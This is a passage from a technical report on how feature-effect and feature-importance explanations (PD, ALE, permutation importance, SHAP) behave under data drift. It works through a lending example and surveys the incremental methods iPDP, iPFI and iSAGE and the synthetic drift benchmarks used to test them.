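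Under virtual drift, a frozen model has only a data term, and even that is zero if the model doesn't use the features that drifted. The table's last row also has no model term, but this assumes that the model has the right form. A straight line, for example, has the wrong form for $y = x^2$. Its least-squares slope is 1 when $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 3 when $x$ is spread evenly between 1 and 2. Retraining after $x$ moves from the first range to the second would therefore triple the estimated effect, even though the relation between $x$ and $y$ never changed. A frozen model's curve would keep its slope of 1, which describes the relation poorly in the new range.

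### When virtual drift changes the shape of a curve

For some models the data term is harmless. If the model is additive in feature $j$, so that $f(x) = g(x_j) + h(x_{-j})$, the data term is

$$E_{P_t}\left[h(X_{-j})\right] - E_{P_s}\left[h(X_{-j})\right]$$

The value $v$ doesn't appear in it, so the whole curve shifts up or down without changing shape. The old plot still correctly shows how much risk falls between two incomes.

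A logistic regression without interaction terms is additive in the log-odds but not in the probability. If one unit of a feature adds 1 to the log-odds, it raises the risk of someone with log-odds of −4 from 1.8% to 4.7%, and the risk of someone with log-odds of −1 from 26.9% to 50%. If the applicants change from mostly low-risk people like the first to mostly higher-risk people like the second, the PD curve for that feature becomes much steeper, although its coefficient is the same. But the curve can't change direction, because the feature raises everyone's predicted risk.

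The same reasoning applies to any model. A PD curve is the average of one curve per applicant, which Muschalik and colleagues call individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. If every individual curve falls, the average also falls, however those applicants are weighted. A new mix of applicants therefore can't make the lender's income curve rise, because predicted risk falls with income for everyone who has any debt. When some individual curves rise and others fall, a new mix can reverse the direction of the average. Suppose each extra year of repayment time lowers the predicted risk by 4 points for applicants with little money left each month and raises it by 2 points for everyone else. The average effect of a year is −2.5 points if three quarters of the applicants have little money left, and +0.5 if only a quarter do.

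The simplest model that behaves this way is $f(x) = x_1 x_2$. Its PD curve for $x_1$ is

$$PD_1(v) = E\left[v X_2\right] = v\,E[X_2]$$

If the mean of $x_2$ moves from +1 to −1, the slope of the curve changes from +1 to −1, though the model doesn't change. Baniecki and colleagues give a similar example with a classifier that predicts class 1 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same sign, so the curve at any positive $x_1$ is the probability that $x_2$ is positive. If $x_2$ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 3, the curve is at 0.25 for negative $x_1$ and 0.75 for positive $x_1$. If $x_2$ is uniformly distributed between −3 and 1, the two values swap.

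This bears on a remark by Muschalik and colleagues. They consider an online model that fits the current data well enough, and they distinguish what real and virtual drift do to its PD curve. Real drift often changes the shape. Virtual drift, they write, ideally leaves the decision boundary alone and changes only the grid points, meaning the range of feature values over which the analyst draws the curve. In the product example the model can be perfect, with $Y = x_1 x_2$ before and after, so the drift is purely virtual and there is nothing for the model to learn. Their statement about the decision boundary is correct in this case. But the curve has reversed, and redrawing the old one over a new range would not reveal it. (Their algorithm doesn't rely on the remark, because it averages over recent observations and so follows the data term as well.)

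The remark holds when drift changes the plotted feature but not the joint distribution of the other features. If every applicant's income rises by 10% and their debts stay the same, the PD curve at a given income doesn't change, and the lender only needs to extend the plot to higher incomes. For additive models, the remark also holds when the other features drift, except that the whole curve may shift up or down.

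ALE curves keep their shape under a different kind of drift, when more people arrive whose debts are typical of their incomes. This is because their shape, unlike their vertical position, depends on how the other features are distributed among people with a given income. Suppose a second applicant identical to D joins the lender's sample of four. The average debt rises from 10 to 11.2, and the drop in the PD curve grows from 20 points to 22.4. The ALE curve still drops by 21.5 points, because the two changes in D's interval are both 8 points and their average is therefore still 8.

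### A change in correlation alone

Virtual drift can also leave the distribution of each individual feature unchanged. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both standard normal, the model stays fixed at $f(x) = x_1 x_2$, and the correlation $\rho$ between the features rises from 0 to 0.8. The PD curve for $x_1$ has the value $v\,E[X_2]$ at $x_1 = v$, so it stays flat at zero because the mean of $x_2$ remains zero.

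The ALE curve adds up the average slope of the model among observations near each value of $x_1$. The slope of $x_1 x_2$ in the direction of $x_1$ is $x_2$, and the average $x_2$ among observations with $x_1 = z$ is $\rho z$. Counting from zero,

$$ALE_1(v) = \int_0^v E\left[X_2 \mid X_1 = z\right] dz = \int_0^v \rho z \, dz = \frac{\rho v^2}{2}$$

This is flat when the correlation is 0 and equals $0.4v^2$ when it is 0.8. Starting the integral elsewhere only moves the curve up or down, as Apley notes. Centred to have a mean of zero, the curve is $\rho(v^2-1)/2$. (The expression $\rho(x_1^2 - 1)$ given earlier for the same model should therefore be halved.)

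The model is the same, but $x_1$ and $x_2$ are now positively correlated. An analyst who saw only the PD curve would conclude that nothing had changed, and one who saw only the ALE curve might conclude that the model had learned a U-shaped effect. Running the frozen model on both data sets would show that the model term is zero and the whole change is in the data term. Checking the features one at a time would not reveal the drift, because both are still standard normal.

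### Permutation importance

Permutation importance depends on a third ingredient, the labels, so it can respond to drift that PD and ALE curves miss. Start with a model that is exactly right and linear in feature $j$:

$$Y = aX_j + r(X_{-j}) + \varepsilon$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ averages zero whatever the features are. Before shuffling, the model's error is $\varepsilon$. Shuffling replaces $X_j$ in the prediction with an independent draw $\tilde{X}_j$ from the same distribution, and the error becomes $\varepsilon + a(X_j - \tilde{X}_j)$. With squared loss, the importance is

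$$PI_j = E\left[\left(\varepsilon + a(X_j - \tilde{X}_j)\right)^2\right] - E\left[\varepsilon^2\right] = a^2 E\left[(X_j - \tilde{X}_j)^2\right] = 2a^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j)$$

The cross term vanishes because the noise has mean zero, and the factor of 2 appears because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, prove a more general version for additive models, in which $aX_j$ can be any function of $X_j$ and the features don't have to be independent.

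The importance depends on the slope only through its square. If real drift changes the slope from 0.1 to −0.1 and the model learns this, the importance stays the same even though the feature now has the opposite effect. Muschalik and colleagues give this kind of missed change as a reason to follow whole curves over time. Virtual drift can change a feature's importance even if the model doesn't change. If the standard deviation of debt doubles, the importance of debt quadruples.

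For a frozen model the result is different. Let the model keep its slope $a$ while the true slope becomes $b$, and let the features be independent. The error is $(b-a)X_j$ plus other terms before shuffling and $bX_j - a\tilde{X}_j$ plus the same terms afterwards, which gives

$$PI_j = 2ab\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j)$$

With $a = 0.1$ and a variance of 100, the importance is 2 when the true slope is also 0.1. The importance falls to 1 if the true slope halves, to 0 if the slope reaches 0, and to −2 if the slope reverses to −0.1. A negative score means shuffling the feature improves the predictions. Fisher and colleagues describe the same possibility for their ratio, which falls below 1 if a model treats a feature as positively related to the outcome when the relation is negative.

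So permutation importance can show a change of sign that the model has missed, but not one that it has learned. Here the score is 0 because the feature has stopped being informative, although the frozen model uses it exactly as much as before. This is easy to misread, since a score of 0 normally suggests that the model doesn't use the feature.

The score $2a^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j)$ does not change when the correlation changes, as long as the model stays correct and keeps its slope. But the conditional version of the score equals $2a^2(1-\rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j)$ for two normal features, so it falls to 36% of its original value when the correlation rises from 0 to 0.8.

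In an example from Gregorutti and colleagues, the marginal score also falls as two features become more correlated, but it falls because their regression coefficients shrink. The two standardized features each have a correlation $\tau$ with the outcome and a correlation $c$ with each other. Each has a regression coefficient of $\tau/(1+c)$ and an importance of $2\left(\tau/(1+c)\right)^2$. With $\tau$ at 0.6, raising $c$ from 0 to 0.8 lowers the coefficient from 0.6 to 0.33 and the importance from 0.72 to 0.22. Holding $\tau$ fixed while $c$ rises means that $P(Y \mid X)$ must change, so this is real drift as well as virtual drift. An analyst who saw only that each feature's correlation with the outcome had not changed could easily mistake it for purely virtual drift.

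### SHAP values and the moving baseline

In a linear model, the SHAP value of feature $j$ is $a(x_j - E[x_j])$, because adding the feature changes the average prediction by this amount whichever features came before it. (If the method fills in missing features conditionally, the formula also requires the features to be independent.)

Suppose each thousand of debt adds 0.1 percentage points to the predicted risk, and an applicant owes 50 thousand. If the average debt in the reference data is 40 thousand, the SHAP value of debt is $0.1 \times (50 - 40) = +1$ point. If the average rises to 60 thousand, the SHAP value is $0.1 \times (50 - 60) = -1$ point. The applicant, the model and the predicted risk are unchanged, but a letter that used to list debt among the reasons for a high risk would now list it among the reasons for a low one. Both letters would be correct for their own reference data,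 because the applicant owes more than the first average and less than the second.

The split into a model term and a data term works here as well:

$$\phi_t - \phi_s = (a_t - a_s)(x_j - \mu_t) - a_s(\mu_t - \mu_s)$$

Here $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$ are the old and new means. A PD curve for the same linear model would only have moved up or down, because its slope doesn't depend on the data. A vertical shift doesn't affect someone reading the slope, but a SHAP value is measured from a baseline, so a shift can change its sign. SHAP values can therefore mislead after virtual drift even for additive models, whose PD curves keep their shape.

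When features interact, a change in their correlation can have the same effect. For $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ and standard normal reference data, the baseline is the average product, which equals the correlation $\rho$, and each feature has a SHAP value of $(x_1 x_2 - \rho)/2$. If both features equal 0.8, each SHAP value is +0.32 when $\rho = 0$ and −0.08 when $\rho = 0.8$. Both features' PD curves are flat at either correlation.

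Conditional fill-in makes even a linear model sensitive to correlation. For $f(x) = ax_1 + bx_2$ and standard normal features, it gives

$$\phi_1 = ax_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}(bx_1 - ax_2), \qquad \phi_2 = bx_2 + \frac{\rho}{2}(ax_2 - bx_1)$$

If $b$ is zero, the frozen model ignores $x_2$, but $x_2$ still gets a credit of $\rho a x_2/2$, so it acquires a SHAP value when the correlation rises from zero. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2025) presents a linear example like this as evidence that SHAP values can reveal a change in correlation that checks on single features miss. This holds for conditional fill-in, but with marginal fill-in each SHAP value in a linear model is the feature's coefficient times $(x_j - E[x_j])$, whatever the correlation.

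### Changed predictions and changed attributions

Mougan and colleagues compare a fixed model's attributions on its training data with its attributions on new data, so that they can use the difference as an alarm. They prove that two inputs with different predictions must have different attributions. An input's attributions add up to its prediction minus the baseline, so two inputs with identical attributions would also have identical predictions. Therefore, when the distribution of predictions changes, the joint distribution of the attributions must change too.

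Drift can change the joint distribution of SHAP values without changing the distribution for any single feature. Take $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ with standard normal features, and let their correlation rise from 0 to 0.8. If missing features are filled in without conditioning on the available ones, each feature's SHAP value is still standard normal, but the variance of the predictions rises from 2 to 3.6. A monitor that checks each feature's SHAP values separately would miss this change.

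The converse of the proposition is false, as Mougan and colleagues show with an example. The model is again $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$. In the training data, $x_1$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ between 1 and 2. In the new data, the two ranges are swapped. The predictions have the same distribution in both, between 1 and 3 with a peak at 2 (the paper calls it uniform, but that doesn't affect the argument). Measured from the training means of 0.5 and 1.5, the SHAP values of $x_1$ move from between −0.5 and 0.5 to between 0.5 and 1.5, and those of $x_2$ move down by the same amount. A lender that monitored only its predicted risks would miss this change in the typical reasons for them.

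Neither result covers real drift with a frozen model. In another of their examples, the coefficients of the true relation change, but the inputs, the fitted regression and the attributions stay the same. A second model fitted to the new labels can have a different distribution of attributions even when the distribution of predictions is unchanged. For instance, if two features with the same distribution swap coefficients, the predictions keep the same distribution, but each feature's SHAP values become more or less spread out.

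Both the proposition and the counterexample depend on a fixed baseline. If the lender recomputes the means from the new data in the swapped-ranges example, $x_1$ has a mean of 1.5 and $x_2$ a mean of 0.5, and all the SHAP values lie between −0.5 and 0.5, as they did in training. The proposition fails in the same way. If each thousand of debt adds 0.1 points to the predicted risk, someone who owes 40 thousand when the average is 30 and someone who owes 60 thousand when the average is 50 both get +1 point for debt, although their predicted risks differ by 2 points. A lender that refreshes its reference data every month keeps each explanation relevant to current applicants, but it also removes part of the drift from the attributions it would need to compare.

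## Methods that update feature effects as the stream arrives

Recomputing PD curves after every update of an online model takes a lot of computation, because each curve needs $n$ model evaluations per grid point and the lender wants a curve for each feature. With 1,000 reference applicants, 10 grid points and 8 features, each update takes 80,000 evaluations, or 3.6 billion over a stream of 45,000 observations. The lender also has to keep the 1,000 applicants in memory.

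When an observation arrives, an incremental method computes one term of the average and blends it into a stored result. Three such methods, from largely the same researchers, are iPDP for partial dependence, iPFI for permutation importance, and iSAGE for an importance score based on Shapley values.

### iPDP, a running average of individual curves

When an observation arrives, iPDP takes four steps for each feature:

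1. It looks up the feature's recent range and spaces $m$ evaluation points evenly across it.
2. It runs the current model at those points and leaves the observation's other features as they are. This gives the observation's individual curve.
3. It moves each stored curve height a small step towards the new curve.
4. It moves each stored grid point by the same fraction towards the matching evaluation point.

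In symbols, with $\tilde{v}_{t,k}$ for the $k$-th evaluation point and $v_{t,k}$ for the stored grid point:

$$\widehat{PD}_{t,k} = (1-\alpha)\,\widehat{PD}_{t-1,k} + \alpha\, f_t(\tilde{v}_{t,k}, x_{t,-j}), \qquad v_{t,k} = (1-\alpha)\,v_{t-1,k} + \alpha\,\tilde{v}_{t,k}$$

The smoothing parameter $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the step size. Suppose the stored curve shows a risk of 30% at an income of 20, and the next applicant owes 20 thousand. The lender's original model gives that applicant a risk of 55% at that income, so with $\alpha$ at 0.001 the stored risk rises to 30.025%. The whole update takes 80 model evaluations instead of 80,000.

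Both running averages start at zero, so they are much too low at first. After 100 observations with $\alpha = 0.001$, the weights add up to 0.095, and a true height of 30% would appear as 2.9%. iPDP therefore divides the heights and the grid points by the sum of the weights, $1-(1-\alpha)^t$, before plotting them.

The method doesn't need to store past applicants, because it averages over the other features as new applicants arrive. It only has to track the recent range of the plotted feature. To find the maximum of the last 2,000 values, for example, it can discard any value that is older and smaller than another, since the discarded value can never become the maximum. This usually leaves only a few values to store, although if the feature falls steadily, the method must keep all 2,000. Analysts who prefer quantiles to extremes can use a small reservoir of values instead. If it has 100 places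 and each new value has a 5% chance of entry, the reservoir represents roughly the last 2,000 observations.

### How much of the curve is old

Muschalik and colleagues prove that the expected height of the stored curve is a weighted average of past PD values:

$$E\left[\widehat{PD}_{t,k}\right] = \alpha \sum_{s=1}^{t} (1-\alpha)^{t-s}\, PD_s(\tilde{v}_{s,k})$$

Each $PD_s$ is computed from the model and the applicants at time $s$, so iPDP follows changes in both the model and the reference data under any kind of drift, but the curve always partly reflects earlier models and applicants. If drift occurs after a long stable period, pre-drift curves still have a weight of $(1-\alpha)^k$ after $k$ new observations. With $\alpha = 0.001$, that is 37% after 1,000 observations and 5% after 3,000.

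Suppose the average debt jumps from 10 to 20 while the model stays frozen. The true PD value at an income of 20 jumps from 30% to 55%, but the iPDP curve shows 45.8% after 1,000 new applicants and 53.8% after 3,000. At 1,200 applicants a month, 3,000 take two and a half months to arrive. If the model is online, its own delay in learning adds to this lag.

A partly old curve can also have a shape that no version of the model ever had. If a feature's effect reverses from a slope of +1 to a slope of −1, the expected slope of the stored curve $k$ observations later is $2(1-\alpha)^k - 1$. With $\alpha$ at 0.001, the expected slope reaches zero after about 693 observations. An analyst would then see a flat line and might conclude that the model ignores the feature, although both the old and the new model respond to it strongly.

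Under a slow, steady drift, the curve lags behind the true effect for as long as the drift continues. The average age of the evaluations in the curve is $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ observations, or 999 when $\alpha$ is 0.001. If the true height rises steadily by 25 points over 10,000 observations, the plotted height settles about 2.5 points below it.

A larger $\alpha$ shortens the lag but makes the curve noisier. For a fixed model and a stable distribution, Muschalik and colleagues show that the variance of a stored height is at most

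$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single prediction at that grid point. A plain average over $N$ observations has a variance of $\sigma^2/N$, so the two are equal when $\alpha = 2/(N+1)$. The table uses the standard deviation of 11 points that the lender's four sample applicants have at an income of 20.

| $\alpha$ | Plain average with the same noise | Half the weight is old after | 5% of the weight is old after | Standard deviation of the curve height |
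|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 199 observations | 69 | 298 | 0.8 points |
| 0.001 | 1,999 | 693 | 2,994 | 0.25 points |
| 0.0001 | 19,999 | 6,931 | 29,956 | 0.08 points |

No value of $\alpha$ suits every stream, but the lender can use more than one. Running the model takes most of the computation, and the same evaluations can update both a fast average and a slow one. A gap between the two that is too large to be noise suggests that something has changed recently.

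A lender could instead recompute all its curves from the last 1,000 applicants once per 1,000 arrivals. Like iPDP, this takes 80 evaluations per arrival on average, and the noise is about the same when iPDP's $\alpha$ is 0.002. The evaluations in iPDP's curve are then about 500 observations old on average. The model behind the periodically recomputed curve is also about 500 observations old on average, but that curve's applicants are about 1,000 observations old. So iPDP's gain in freshness is fairly modest. iPDP also spreads the work evenly over the stream and doesn't have to store applicants.

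### A moving grid and a bending curve

When virtual drift moves the range of the plotted feature, iPDP averages the old and new grid points as well as the curve's heights at those points. This can put the curve in the wrong place even if the model never changes. Suppose $f(x) = x^2$ and a grid point moves from 0 to 2, where the height changes from 0 to 4. If the old and new positions have equal weight, iPDP plots the point (1, 2), but $f(1) = 1$.

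For $x^2$, the error equals the weighted variance of the positions that went into the grid point. If $w$ is the weight on the old position and the point has moved by a distance $D$, the error is $w(1-w)D^2$. In this example, with $\alpha = 0.001$, the error peaks at 1 after about 693 observations and is still 0.19 after 3,000. During the move, the estimate is too high for any curve that bends upwards and too low for any that bends downwards.

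The lender's income curve bends upwards. With an average debt of 10, the true PD value is 30% at an income of 20 and 17.5% at 40. Halfway through a move between those incomes, iPDP plots 23.75% at an income of 30, where the true value is 21.7%. The curve is almost straight at the top of the income range, so the same kind of move causes little error there. Halfway between incomes of 100 and 200, iPDP plots 8.75%, and the true value is 8.3%.

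Muschalik and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the model is locally linear. For a fixed model and distribution, they prove that the corrected curve is right on average if the model is linear across all the positions that each grid point has occupied. (They state the same result for the uncorrected curve, but its weights add up to less than 1, so at any finite time the result also requires the line to pass through the origin.) Local linearity is a reasonable assumption when the grid points barely move, but it describes decision trees poorly because they predict in steps. If a grid point crosses a step, iPDP plots intermediate heights that the model never predicts.

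With a fixed grid, the correction is exact for a curve of any shape, as long as the model is fixed and the distribution is stable. But the lender would have to choose the grid's range in advance, and the grid could later cover incomes that nobody has any more.

### iPFI, a running permutation importance

Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2022), in *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)*, apply the running average to permutation importance. An ordinary shuffle needs the whole data set, including observations that have yet to arrive. iPFI instead draws one earlier observation $x_r$ at random, copies its value of feature $j$ into the new observation, and measures how much the model's loss rises:

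$$\widehat{PI}_t = (1-\alpha)\,\widehat{PI}_{t-1} + \alpha\left[L\left(y_t, f_t(x_{r,j}, x_{t,-j})\right) - L\left(y_t, f_t(x_t)\right)\right]$$

Suppose applicant B's loan ends in default. The original model gave B a 25% risk of default, so the squared error is 0.5625. If iPFI replaces B's income with D's income of 100, the predicted risk falls to 10% and the error rises to 0.81, which contributes +0.2475 to the importance of income. If B had repaid, the same replacement would have contributed −0.0525. A single contribution means little, but if a quarter of borrowers like B default, the contributions average +0.0225.

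One feature takes two model evaluations, and eight features take nine, because the unaltered prediction serves them all. Unlike iPDP, the method needs labels.

Fumagalli and colleagues also correct a small bias in the ordinary score. A random shuffle leaves one value in its original place on average, which scales the score down by a factor of $(N-1)/N$. This lowers the score by a quarter with four borrowers but hardly matters with 1,000. iPFI avoids the bias by drawing replacements only from earlier observations, so it never replaces a value with itself.

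Their theorems concern the expected score, meaning the average over the random draws of replacement values. For a fixed model and a stable distribution, the only bias comes from starting the average at zero, and it shrinks by a factor of $1-\alpha$ with each observation. When the model changes, let $\delta$ be the largest average difference between the current model's predictions and any earlier model's on ordinary observations, and let $\delta_S$ be the same for observations with a replaced value. Then the bias is at most

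$$\delta + \delta_S$$

plus the start-up term. If those differences are at most 2 and 3 percentage points, and the loss is the absolute error, the expected score is within 5 points of the current model's importance. The bound depends on the largest difference since the start of the stream, so one big change in the model loosens it permanently, even though the running average gradually forgets the old model.

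The proof assumes that all observations are independent draws from one distribution, so it covers a model that is still learning from a stable stream but not concept drift. For example, if the standard deviation of debt doubles, the importance of debt in a frozen model rises at once and the running average lags behind. The bound would leave no bias here after the start-up period, because a frozen model has $\delta = \delta_S = 0$.

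### Where the replacement values come from

iPFI can't store the whole stream, so it keeps a reservoir, a small sample of past observations from which it draws. Fumagalli and colleagues compare two ways of filling it. Under uniform sampling, every past observation is equally likely to supply the replacement value. To achieve this with a fixed number of places, the reservoir admits new observations less and less often as the stream grows. Under geometric sampling, every new observation enters and pushes out a randomly chosen old one. With $L$ places, the probability of drawing the observation that arrived $a$ steps ago is

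$$\frac{1}{L}\left(1-\frac{1}{L}\right)^{a-1}$$

With 100 places, about half the draws come from the last 69 observations.

After a drift, geometric sampling replaces old observations much faster than uniform sampling does. Suppose the distribution changes after 10,000 observations. After another 1,000, uniform sampling still takes 91% of its values from before the change, and that share falls to 5% only after 190,000 new observations. Geometric sampling that stores 100 observations reaches 5% after about 300.

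Old values can combine with new ones into inputs that no longer occur. Suppose incomes and debts both double, so that applicant D now earns 200 and owes 32. If iPFI replaces D's income with the lowest recent one, 40, the resulting applicant owes 80% of their income, which is unrealistic, as it was in the original sample. But if iPFI draws the lowest old income, 20, the debt is 160% of income, and the original model predicts a risk of 85%. The measured importance of income then depends partly on the model's predictions for inputs unlike those of any current applicant. Fumagalli and colleagues recommend geometric sampling when the features drift and consider uniform sampling suitable when the features don't drift.

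For a fixed model, the theorems give a bound on the variance of order $\alpha \log(1/\alpha)$ with uniform sampling and of order $\alpha + 1/L$ with geometric sampling. The $1/L$ term arises because the proof ignores the turnover of the reservoir, so it doesn't show that a small reservoir adds noise that a smaller $\alpha$ can't remove. The chance that two draws made $k$ observations apart return the same stored observation shrinks in proportion to $(1-1/L)^k$, and a calculation that includes this gives a bound of order $\alpha$. This is consistent with the observation in the paper that the length of the reservoir had little effect on the scores, while $\alpha$ had a large one.

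### iSAGE, a running Shapley importance

Permutation importance removes one feature while the model still has all the others, and its scores don't add up to any particular quantity. SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2020, measures how much lower the model's average loss is than the loss from always predicting the mean, then divides that difference among the features by the Shapley rule. Unlike SHAP values, which divide up a single prediction, SAGE values divide up the model's performance over a whole data set.

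*iSAGE* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a running average. For each labelled observation, it puts the features in a random order, starts from a running mean of the predictions, and reveals the observation's features one at a time. At each step, it fills in the hidden features with values from a reservoir, averages the predictions over $M$ such fill-ins, and computes the loss. It then blends the fall in loss from revealing each feature into that feature's stored score, with weight $\alpha$.

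Applicant B from the earlier example defaults on the loan. The mean prediction is 17%, so the squared error starts at 0.689. If iSAGE reveals income first, the average prediction rises to 25% and the error falls to 0.563. Revealing debt next leaves the prediction at 25%, so income gets all 0.126 of the credit. If iSAGE reveals debt first, the prediction is 20%, so debt gets 0.049 and income gets the remaining 0.077. The credits add up to 0.126 in either order. The stored scores therefore always add up to a running average of how much the model reduces the error compared with the mean prediction, which makes their size easier to interpret than that of permutation scores.

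The reservoir version ignores correlations between the revealed and the hidden features. For a conditional version, Muschalik and colleagues train a Hoeffding Adaptive Tree to predict each feature from the others, and they keep a geometric reservoir at every leaf. To fill in a hidden income, iSAGE passes the applicant down the income tree. It follows the applicant's value at splits on revealed features, and at splits on hidden ones it picks a branch at random, in proportion to how many past observations took it. It then draws an income from the leaf's reservoir. This preserves the relationship between a hidden feature and the revealed ones, but iSAGE draws each hidden feature separately, so two hidden features can still form an unrealistic pair. The trees also have to relearn after a drift, which adds another delay.

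The theorems for iSAGE cover only a fixed model and a stable distribution. Muschalik and colleagues explain that analyzing a changing model or distribution would need strong assumptions about the data and how well the model fits. They state that the scores converge to the SAGE values as $t$ and $M$ grow, but they prove this only for the expected scores. With a fixed $\alpha$, the scores keep fluctuating, with a variance of order $\alpha$.

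The condition on $M$ also matters in practice because, with squared error, an average of $M$ independent fill-ins overstates the loss by the variance of a single fill-in prediction divided by $M$. This happens while features are still hidden, so it shifts credit from features early in the order to later ones. The total stays correct, and the random orders even out some of the shift, but a feature's score can still be off when $M$ is small.

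### Running averages and sliding windows

A sliding window is the main alternative to a running average. The lender stores the last $w$ observations and recomputes the explanation from them with the current model. In a running average, each old observation's contribution instead comes from the model in use when it arrived. A window of 1,000 observations requires about 1,000 times as many evaluations per update as a running average.

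This favours the running average for importance scores. In the linear example with independent features, a model with slope $a$ on data with true slope $b$ has an importance of $2ab\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j)$. Suppose the variance is 100, the true slope changes from 0.1 to −0.1 and, for simplicity, the model learns the new slope immediately. The correct importance is 2 before and after the drift, and the running average stays at 2. When half of the window's data is from before the drift, the current model's importance is −2 on that half and 2 on the other, so the window gives an importance of 0. Muschalik and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why a sliding-window version of SAGE did worse than iSAGE around the drifts in their trials.

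For PD curves, a window can work better than a running average. The same model's curve has a slope of −0.1 whichever applicants the lender uses, so the window gives the correct slope as soon as the model has changed. The running average still contains curves from the old model and passes through a flat line as it moves toward the correct slope. An analyst who can run the evaluations may therefore prefer a window for effect curves, even if a running average works better for importance scores.

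### One update rule, and what has followed

In 2024 the same group put the three methods into a common framework. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, in *Explaining Change in Models and Data with Global Feature Importance and Effects*, write the update as

$$\phi_t(S) = (1-\alpha)\,\phi_{t-1}(S) + \alpha\,\lambda_{f_t}(x_t, y_t, S, \mathcal{P})$$

Here $S$ is the feature or group of features, $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of altered observations on which the method runs the model, and $\lambda$ is one observation's contribution. The computing requirements in the table are for 8 features, 10 grid points and 5 fill-ins.

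| Method | Contribution of one observation | Needs labels | Data to store | Evaluations per observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPDP | Its individual curve | No | Recent range of each feature | 80 |
| iPFI | The rise in loss when one feature takes an earlier value | Yes | A reservoir | 9 |
| iSAGE | The fall in loss as its features appear in random order | Yes | A reservoir, or a tree per feature | About 40 |

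The paper suggests extending the rule to Shapley interactions, which credit groups of features as well as single ones. The rule applies less directly to ALE curves because an observation is informative only about the interval it falls in. Each interval would need its own running average, and intervals with few new observations would stay out of date longest.

Paupério, Risca and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Anomaly Detection for Industrial IoT Data Streams*, apply iPDP to an online isolation forest, which scores how unusual a machine's sensor readings are without needing labels. They place 20 points between each feature's current minimum and maximum, and warn that regions with little data can bias the curves. They also compute an importance score from how far the individual curves deviate from their running average. In an additive model, though, a feature's individual curves differ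 only by vertical shifts caused by the other features. Unless the score accounts for this, a feature with the same steep effect on every observation could score no higher than one the model ignores.

Other methods change what gets updated, or when. *Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking* (2025) describes a method that computes SHAP values when it detects drift and otherwise uses a score specific to decision trees that takes less computation. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (2026) aims to keep a population of explanations valid as the classifier changes, where each explanation tells a person what would have to change for a different outcome. *Closed-Form Predicate-Level Shapley Attribution for Sliding-Window Aggregates* (2026) gives formulas for updating Shapley attributions directly from the change in a window. The formulas apply to sums, averages and variances over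 the window, not to the predictions of a learned model.

Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, still calls the incremental methods preliminary. He points out that existing quality measures assess an explanation at a single moment, while explanations on a stream also need to be assessed over time. For example, a fidelity score for today's iPDP curve can measure how far the curve is from the current model, but not whether that distance is shrinking.

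## Experiments on synthetic streams where the drift is known

A lender can rarely say exactly when or how its borrowers changed. Most experiments on drift therefore use synthetic streams, in which a program draws each observation at random and labels it by a rule the experimenter chose. The experimenter can replace the rule after a set number of observations and repeat the run with different random numbers. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) gives these as the main reasons drift studies use such streams, and warns that the streams may not represent real data reliably.

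### Four common generators

The Agrawal generator, from 1993, creates loan applicants with six numerical and three categorical features and has ten rules for labelling them. One rule uses only age and salary. It puts an applicant in class A in the cases below and in class B otherwise.

| Age | Salary for class A |
|---|---|
| Under 40 | 50,000 to 100,000 |
| 40 to 59 | 75,000 to 125,000 |
| 60 or over | 25,000 to 75,000 |

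Ages are spread evenly from 20 to 80 and salaries from 20,000 to 150,000, so exact feature effects can be calculated for a model that follows the rule perfectly. Fumagalli and colleagues do this for permutation importance. Shuffling causes an error only if it changes the class. In every age group, 5/13 of the salary range leads to class A, so replacing an applicant's salary with a random one changes the class with probability 2 × 5/13 × 8/13, which gives salary an importance of 0.47. A new age can change the class only for salaries between 25,000 and 125,000, which make up 10/13 of the range. Within that range it does so with probability 4/9, so the importance of age is 10/13 × 4/9, or 0.34. The other seven features have an importance of zero. The PD curve for salary, which can also be worked out by hand, rises in steps from 0 to 2/3, stays there between 50,000 and 100,000, and then falls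 back to 0.

The other three generators are simpler. The rotating hyperplane labels observations by which side of a straight boundary they fall on, and slowly turns the boundary. Sine uses a boundary shaped like a sine wave. SEA compares the sum of two numerical features with a threshold, which moves when there is drift. These generators are old, but *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (November 2026) still used Agrawal, Sine and SEA, among others, to compare ten drift detectors.

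### Changing the rule or swapping the features

Fumagalli and colleagues trained an adaptive random forest of 50 trees on two Agrawal streams and tracked its permutation importance with iPFI, the running average described earlier. Each stream had a drift after 10,000 observations. In one, they replaced the rule based on age and salary with one based on age and education. The distribution of the applicants' features stayed the same, so this was pure real drift. In the other, they swapped the values of the two important features, education and age, with those of two unimportant ones, car and salary. They also call this real drift, but it changes the distribution of the features, so this report classes it as mixed drift.

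In both streams, the scores began to change as soon as the drift happened, and they stayed close to scores that Fumagalli and colleagues recomputed from scratch at fixed intervals. An analyst relying on the scores from before the rule change would still rank salary first, although the new rule does not depend on it.

The forest also relied on commission, which the age and salary rule doesn't use, because the generator makes commission depend on salary. According to the iSAGE paper by Muschalik and colleagues, applicants who earn more than 75,000 get no commission, and everybody else gets a random amount between 10,000 and 75,000. Applicants aged 60 or over are in class A if their salary is between 25,000 and 75,000. A tree that assigns class A to everyone in this age group who gets a commission is therefore wrong only about those who earn less than 25,000, who are 4% of the age group. A random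 forest is even more likely to use commission in place of salary, because salary may not be among the features available at a node.

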